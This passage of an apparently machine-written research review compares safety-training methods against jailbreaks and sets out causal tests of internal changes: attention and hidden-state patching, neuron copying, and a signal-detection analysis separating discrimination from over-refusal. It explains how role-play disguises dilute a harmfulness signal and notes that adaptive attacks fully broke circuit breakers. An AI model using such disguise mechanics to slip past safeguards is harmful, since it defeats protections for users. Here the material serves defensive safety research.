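| | SInternal | 19.2 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 90 | 33.3 | 2.0 |

SInternal did better than STAR-1 on every jailbreak test and refused fewer harmless prompts, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain its advantage. However, it had about three times as many training examples, some of them based on WildJailbreak requests. The appendix implies that these requests were undisguised, in which case the disguises in the test were still new to the model.

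The written critique matters more than the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 14B model on verdicts alone, its rate on Fortress was 46.8%, not far below the original model's, while training on critiques alone lowered it to 18.8%. Most of SafeKey's gain, by contrast, came from classifiers that use only a safety label, so the two methods may work differently.

One explanation is that the model learns to check its own plans as it reasons. GPT-4o detected such checks in 50.4% of the 14B model's responses to jailbreaks, up from 16.0% in the original model, and nearly all responses with a check were safe. But checking can account for only part of the gain, because the published rates imply that responses without a check also improved, from about 17% safe to 58%. In the 8B model, SInternal and STAR-1 had almost the same overall safety by this measure (65.2% and 64.8%), so SInternal's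 advantage over STAR-1 also depends on which judge is used.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure hidden states or attention, so the claim that the model has "internalized" safety rests on its behavior. Their only related measurement is the output divergence that Qi and colleagues used, which was higher for SInternal throughout harmful answers.

### A harmful goal diluted among harmless concepts

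Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, start from a mathematical model of why disguises work. (The first author is not the Wei of *Jailbroken*.) They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept $c_0$ and $k$ harmless ones, such as a role-play setting:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k\right)$$

The concepts are orthogonal unit vectors. The safety signal is $w \cdot x_0$, where $w \cdot c_0 = \delta$ and $w$ is orthogonal to every harmless concept. The signal is $\delta$ for the plain harmful request and $\delta/(k+1)$ for the disguised one. With $\delta = 0.4$ and $k = 3$, disguising the request lowers the signal from 0.4 to 0.1.

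Safety reasoning can restore the signal. In the model, each step names the harmful goal and judges it harmful, and attending to $t$ such steps has the effect of adding $\eta t(1-\delta)c_0$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The signal becomes

$$\frac{\delta + \eta t(1-\delta)}{k+1}$$

Five steps at $\eta = 0.1$ give a signal of $(0.4 + 0.3)/4 = 0.175$. Wei and colleagues assume that the model refuses only if the signal returns to $\delta$, which takes 20 steps here. In general, it takes $k\delta/(\eta(1-\delta))$ steps, which is proportional to the number of harmless concepts, $k$.

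This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Real transformers normalize their hidden states, and rescaling $x_0$ to length 1 would give a starting signal of 0.2, so seven steps would be enough. The number of steps required would then grow roughly with the square root of $k$.

The model also uses a simplified form of attention in which every repeated judgment adds its full effect. After 20 steps, $w \cdot c_0$ is 1.6, although the update is meant to bring it to 1. If it stopped at 1, the signal for this prompt could never exceed 0.25, and no amount of reasoning would produce a refusal. Most importantly, every reasoning step in the model already identifies the harmful goal, which a good disguise makes difficult.

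Wei and colleagues also used keywords such as "illegal" and "cannot" to count safety-related sentences in the reasoning of Qwen3 1.7B. On the most complex of three jailbreak levels, these sentences made up 24.8% of the reasoning when the model refused and 6.4% when it complied. But a model also writes such words after it has decided to refuse, so the difference could be either a cause or a result of refusal.

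RAPO, the training method, first teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis. It then uses RL to reward safety analyses whose length and depth suit the prompt's complexity, refusals of harmful requests, and useful answers to harmless ones. The table shows harmfulness rates in percent. HarmBench's classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer. The STAR-1 column shows results for models trained on the STAR-1 data set instead of with RAPO.

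| Model | Test | Original | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | SorryBench with attacks | 16.6 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| | WildJailbreak | 62.3 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SorryBench with attacks | 49.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| | WildJailbreak | 70.9 | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | SorryBench with attacks | 31.2 | 19.4 | 5.7 |
| | WildJailbreak | 68.7 | 49.4 | 5.6 |

SorryBench is a better out-of-distribution test than WildJailbreak. The RL stage used 300 jailbreaks from WildTeaming, the project that also produced WildJailbreak, so the attacks in those two sets are probably similar. PAIR and TAP, two attacks that adapt to the model, still succeeded 14% to 19% of the time. RAPO also reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts the models answered, by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points.

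The ablations suggest that safety analysis helps mainly when training also rewards the model for acting on it. In Qwen3 1.7B, the rate on WildJailbreak was 36.1% after the first stage. RL lowered it to 34.4% when it rewarded only the safety analysis, 22.3% when it rewarded only the final answer, and 15.8% when it rewarded both.

Wei and colleagues did not measure any internals, but others could test their dilution model by checking whether a harmfulness signal in the hidden states weakens steadily as they add harmless material to the same request.

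### How the internal changes compare

None of these studies measured attention to a restatement, so they have no equivalent of SafeKey's attention result. Their hidden-state results do not show a common change. Circuit breakers and representation bending pushed the representations of harmful and harmless text apart, while latent adversarial training appeared to bring them closer together. Gains in the table are changes in harmfulness rate unless otherwise noted.

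| Method | Gain on unfamiliar prompts | Internal change measured | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on recovery from harmful openings | GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B, 51.0% to 1.6% | None; output probabilities changed at later tokens | No internal test |
| Penalizing base-favored tokens | GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B, 51.0% to 0.4% | None; output probabilities only | On outputs, with prefill attacks |
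| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, 38.1% to 3.8% on average; adaptive attacks later reached 100% success | Hidden states on harmful text turned away from the original's | No |
| Representation bending | Llama 3 8B, 34.0% to 3.1% on average, including one familiar test | Greater distance between harmful and harmless prompts | No |
| Latent adversarial training | Not measured by Abbas and colleagues | Differences concentrated in two directions; more overlap in plots | Ablation of the refusal direction, on plain requests only |
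| SInternal | WildJailbreak, 14B model, 44.4% to 6.8% | None; output probabilities only | No |
| RAPO | SorryBench with attacks, Qwen3 8B, 16.6% to 2.7% | None | No |

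## Testing whether an internal change causes safety on unfamiliar prompts

Few methods that make models safer on unfamiliar prompts come with a causal test of the internal change thought to make them work. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Control | Common false positive |
|---|---|---|
| The change accompanies the safety gain | A copy with the same training except for the method under test | Training changes many things that don't affect behavior |
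| The change predicts which unfamiliar prompts the model handles safely | Safe and harmful answers to prompts with the same disguise | The measurement picks up an answer the model has already settled on |
| Undoing the change removes the gain | An equally large change elsewhere in the model, plus a test on ordinary tasks | The intervention damages the model |
| Producing the change alone yields the gain | An equally large random change, plus a test on harmless prompts | The model refuses everything, or the intervention copies over a finished decision |

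### Changes that accompany or predict the gain

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to refuse, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. LoRA shifted hidden states more than full fine-tuning did on jailbreaks, and less on harmless prompts. One would expect this from a mechanism that acts only on harmful requests, but it is the weakest kind of evidence because the size of a shift doesn't show that it affects the answer.

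The parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning are often not the most important to its behavior. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much attention changed in each layer, then used a gradient-based estimate, checked by patching, to find the components each task depended on. The layers that changed most were largely not the ones containing the most important components. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which training raised an attention-based measure of learning from examples in the prompt to its maximum, but the learning itself did not appear. Neither study concerns safety, but both are reasons not to infer much from SafeKey's increased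 attention to the restated request.

Attention can also predict a model's behavior accurately without causing it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In five models, the attention of certain heads to the letter in the cue predicted whether the model gave in, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.995. But the researchers measured attention where the model produces its answer, so a head may attend to "B" because the model is about to choose it. When they scaled the attention of three such heads in Tulu 3 8B to match a later checkpoint, the model's behavior moved no closer to that checkpoint's.

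For jailbreaks, researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the signal while the model is still reading the request.

### Restoring the old model's attention or hidden states

A stronger test puts the old internals back into the new model. For SafeKey, the old model would be the copy with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the new one the SafeKey model. To restore attention, researchers would:

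1. Run the old model on a prompt and record its attention weights in the chosen layers.
2. Run the new model on the same tokens, using the recorded weights in those layers instead of its own.
3. Let the new model choose the next token, add it to the text, and repeat both runs.

In the chosen layers, a head's output at token $i$ becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{\text{old}}_{ij}\, v^{\text{new}}_j W^{\text{new}}_O$$

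The head attends to the same tokens as in the old model, but the information it sends still comes from the new model. As a check, replacing a model's attention weights with its own recorded weights should leave its output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test without the third step, since their questions needed only single-letter answers. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the final RL stage made cues more influential. They swapped the attention weights of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after RL. In both models and both directions, the swap moved the cue's influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

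Their controls show that such a result can easily mislead. At first, some random sets of layers in Tulu had about as large an effect as the middle layers, but those sets included layer 17, which contains another important head. After the researchers excluded that layer, all 20 new random sets per model changed the cue's influence by less than 30%. They had identified layer 17's role using the same questions, so that part of the result needs confirmation on new ones.

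In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, which raised its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI from 0% to 59.6%. They then copied hidden states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the reply's first token. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the safety-trained model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones.

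They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But the final layer's hidden state also contains the effects of every earlier layer, and the model computes the next token directly from it, so copying it would restore the preference no matter where in the network the damage occurred. Copying only what the final layer adds would be a better test of that layer.

Researchers can also restore a single direction, such as the harmfulness direction $\hat r$:

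$$h' = h_{\text{new}} + \big(\hat r \cdot (h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}})\big)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $h_{\text{old}} = (2, 5)$, $h_{\text{new}} = (6, 1)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (2, 1)$. The first number returns to its old value, while the second keeps its new one.

Restoring the old value is a more precise test than removing the direction, because removal can also suppress behavior the model had before training. Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied a different behavior in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, training models to follow information in the prompt when it contradicts what they had memorized. One kind of supervised training raised the rate of this behavior by about 0.06. Subtracting a direction estimated before training then lowered the rate by about 0.41 compared with subtracting a random vector of the same length. The two figures use slightly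 different measures, but the drop is so much larger than the gain that part of it must come from behavior the model already had.

Setting a component to zero creates another problem, because its value may never be zero in normal use. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average on safe prompts and compares the effect with that of doing the same to 300 control neurons. It then repeats the search to find backup neurons that compensate for the first ones.

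### The share of the gain that passes through a change

Let $H_{\text{old}}$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' harmfulness rates, and $H_{\text{restored}}$ the new model's rate with one old component put back. The share of the gain that passes through that component is

$$S = \frac{H_{\text{restored}} - H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, training lowers the rate of harmful responses to disguised requests from 42% to 22%, and restoring the old attention weights raises it to 27%. A quarter of the gain therefore depends on the attention change, since $(27 - 22)/(42 - 22) = 0.25$.

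Measuring such a share accurately takes many prompts. With 250 prompts, the difference between 27% and 22% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent. The true share could then be anywhere from below zero to about 0.6. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,500 prompts, or possibly fewer if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

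The set of prompts must also stay fixed. If researchers drop prompts on which the altered model writes nonsense, the intervention changes which prompts they count. Gupta and Gupta found that a similar problem changed one of their estimates by a factor of four.

### Patching and attention knockout in vision-language models

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues used a similar ratio in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (October 2026) to trace safety judgments through vision-language models, which process images and text together. They built pairs of inputs that differ only in one word or one small part of the image. For example, with a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, changing "behind" the railing to "beyond" it makes a safe place to stand unsafe. The model answers "Yes" if the combination of image and request is safe and "No" if it isn't.

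They copied hidden states from the safe input's run into the unsafe input's run and measured how much this closed the gap between the two inputs' probabilities of "Yes". In early layers of the three main models, copying the changed word's state closed the gap almost completely. In middle layers, copying the states of the text after that word closed 52% to 79% of the gap at the peak. Copying the last token's state had almost no effect until a layer 54% to 70% of the way through the model, and from that layer on it closed over 90% of the gap.

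Patching shows where the information is but not how it got there. To trace its path, the researchers used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens in a few consecutive layers, and measured how much of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. Blocking the last token from attending to the changed word left at least 92% of the difference. Blocking it from attending to the text after that word left only 18% to 51% in the layers that mattered most, and blocking both left 12% to 20%. The last token therefore gets most of its information about the changed word indirectly, from the text in between.

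These experiments compare two inputs in one model, so they show where a judgment forms but not what training changed. One result still relates to SafeKey's attempt to make models rely more on relevant text. The models often recognized a hazard in the image but still judged the combination safe. In these cases, the text after the image attended less to the hazard. Strengthening attention from this text to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe" corrected 32 of 59 such errors, while none of the four alternatives corrected more than 18.

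The number of image pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 66 to 93 out of 180, so the models weren't simply calling more inputs unsafe. Strengthening the same attention in later layers corrected only one error. SafeKey measures attention only in the last layer, so this is another reason to doubt that its measurement captures what makes the model safer.

### Why two shares need not add up to one

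The effect of an attention change can depend on whether hidden states have changed too. In each of the invented cases below, the harmfulness rate is 42% with neither change and 22% with both.

| How the changes combine | Rate with only the attention change (%) | Rate with only the hidden-state change (%) | Attention's share | Hidden states' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 37 | 27 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
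| Either is enough | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 42 | 42 | 1 | 1 |

Undoing the attention change leaves only the hidden-state change, so attention's share of the safety gain is calculated from the rate in the third column. If either change alone can produce the whole gain, undoing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. If the gain requires both, undoing either one removes it, so each appears to account for all of it. Testing both changes together, and each one alone in the old model, would distinguish these cases.

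Shares can also overlap because one component affects another. In Tulu, swapping the six middle layers' attention moved the cue's influence 72% of the way in one direction, and swapping layer 17's moved it 68%. Swapping all seven together moved it 88%, although the separate shares add up to 140%. The middle layers may work partly by changing what layer 17 receives, in which case both swaps undo part of the same effect. The shares for attention and hidden states will often overlap in this way, because each layer computes its attention weights from hidden states.

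### Producing the gain by copying neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether copying neuron activations from a safer model could reproduce its safety, including on jailbreaks. They trained three models with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on safety data. In each model, they selected the 20,000 MLP neurons whose activations DPO changed most, about 3% to 6% of the total. As the pre-DPO model generated its answer, they replaced these neurons' activations at every token with those from the DPO model.

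A separate model scored how unsafe the answers were. The published average scores imply that copying reproduced these shares of DPO's gain:

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Copying a small fraction of neurons reproduced about three-quarters of the safety gain on JailBreakLLMs, a collection of jailbreak prompts. This share was lower than on BeaverTails in every model, so other changes may matter more on jailbreaks. The training adjusted only the MLPs, so a model can become safer on jailbreaks without training its attention parameters.

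Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. But random neurons had changed less during DPO, so copying them altered the model less, which weakens this control. A fairer control would alter the model by the same amount. The copied activations may also encode that the DPO model will refuse, rather than only the processing that leads to the refusal.

Chen and colleagues checked that the altered models still predicted ordinary text well, but this doesn't show whether they refused harmless requests more often. *PatchBench* (2026) can test this. It contains 400 jailbreaks that researchers confirmed had worked on particular models, and tests whether an intervention also blocks reworded versions without blocking similar harmless prompts.

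### Whether the model simply refuses more

A method can make a model less harmful on unfamiliar prompts by making it more likely to refuse every prompt, harmful or not. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from an improved ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It assumes that each prompt produces an internal suspicion score and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages.

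Let $p_H$ be the share of harmful prompts the model handles safely and $p_F$ the share of harmless prompts it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so $z(0.5) = 0$. Then

$$d' = z(p_H) - z(p_F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(p_H) + z(p_F)\right]$$

Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages. The threshold, $c$, is zero when it lies halfway between them and negative when the model refuses more readily.

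In SafeKey's 7B results, for example, harmfulness on WildJailbreak was 42.0% with SFT and 22.4% with SafeKey, so $p_H$ is 58.0% for SFT and 77.6% for SafeKey. $p_F$ is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, which was 22.8% for SFT and 29.6% for SafeKey.

| Version | $z(p_H)$ | $z(p_F)$ | Discrimination $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.20 | −0.75 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| SafeKey | 0.76 | −0.54 | 1.30 | −0.11 |

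Discrimination rose by 0.35, and the threshold moved 0.38 towards refusal. If the SFT model had become more likely to refuse, enough to match SafeKey's refusals on XSTest, but no better at discrimination, its harmfulness rate would have fallen to about 34%. On these assumptions, the greater tendency to refuse explains about 8 points of the 20-point drop, and better discrimination explains the other 12.

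The rise in discrimination is less certain than the threshold shift. With 250 prompts in each set, its 95% margin of error is about 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the threshold. For the 8B model, the same calculation gives a rise in discrimination of 0.16 and a threshold shift towards refusal of 0.24. For the 14B model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.30.

The calculation also combines results from two different prompt sets, and XSTest's harmless questions are not written like jailbreaks. A model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak would do better on the jailbreak set without doing worse on XSTest, which would look like an improved ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

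*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Training an 8B model only on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 11.5% to 2–3%. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts written like jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. By the same formula, discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts fell from about 2.0 to 0.9–1.4.

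An answer that the judge doesn't rate harmful also isn't necessarily a refusal. Zhou and colleagues counted only the highest harm rating as harmful, so SafeKey's $p_H$ includes partly harmful answers and useless replies. Scoring refusals the same way on harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts would avoid both problems. Researchers could also add a refusal direction to the SFT model until it refuses as many harmless prompts as SafeKey, then compare the two models on harmful prompts.

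### Whether the test prompts resemble the training data

A model may also do well on a supposedly unfamiliar test because its training data contained similar prompts. This overlap alone can't explain SafeKey's advantage over SFT, since both models trained on the same examples. But SafeKey's classifiers could have helped the model memorize features that those examples share with the test prompts. Removing test prompts that closely resemble training prompts, or leaving an entire type of attack out of training, would help rule this out.

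The data used to find an internal change should also be separate from the data used to test it. Gupta and colleagues chose their middle layers using some kinds of cue, then tested the attention swap on two other kinds. The swap still moved behavior 48% to 78% of the way in the three comparisons where RL had a measurable effect. A jailbreak study could similarly choose layers using role-play prompts and test them on persuasion or cipher prompts.

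Researchers should also measure the share of the gain on the unfamiliar prompts. On plain requests from StrongREJECT, the 8B SFT model already gave almost no harmful answers, so one or two changed answers could move the share from zero to one.

### Whether the written reasoning makes the difference

The reasoning a model writes before answering can account for much of a safety gain. When two models write different reasoning, their attention and hidden states differ partly because they are processing different words.

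Qi and colleagues found that supplying the start of a refusal can make base Llama 2 much safer without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in two fine-tuned Llama models, where the harmfulness rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. When Tulu wrote out its reasoning first, the rate at which it followed misleading cues fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

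Researchers could separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model by giving the SFT model SafeKey's reasoning and giving SafeKey the SFT model's reasoning. If whether an answer is harmful depends mainly on which model's reasoning was supplied, then most of the safety gain comes through the text.

A test that restores the old attention weights would also need two versions. In the first, the model writes its reasoning with the old weights. In the second, researchers keep the new model's original reasoning and restore the old weights only for the final answer. If harmful answers return only in the first version, the attention change makes the model safer by altering the reasoning it writes.
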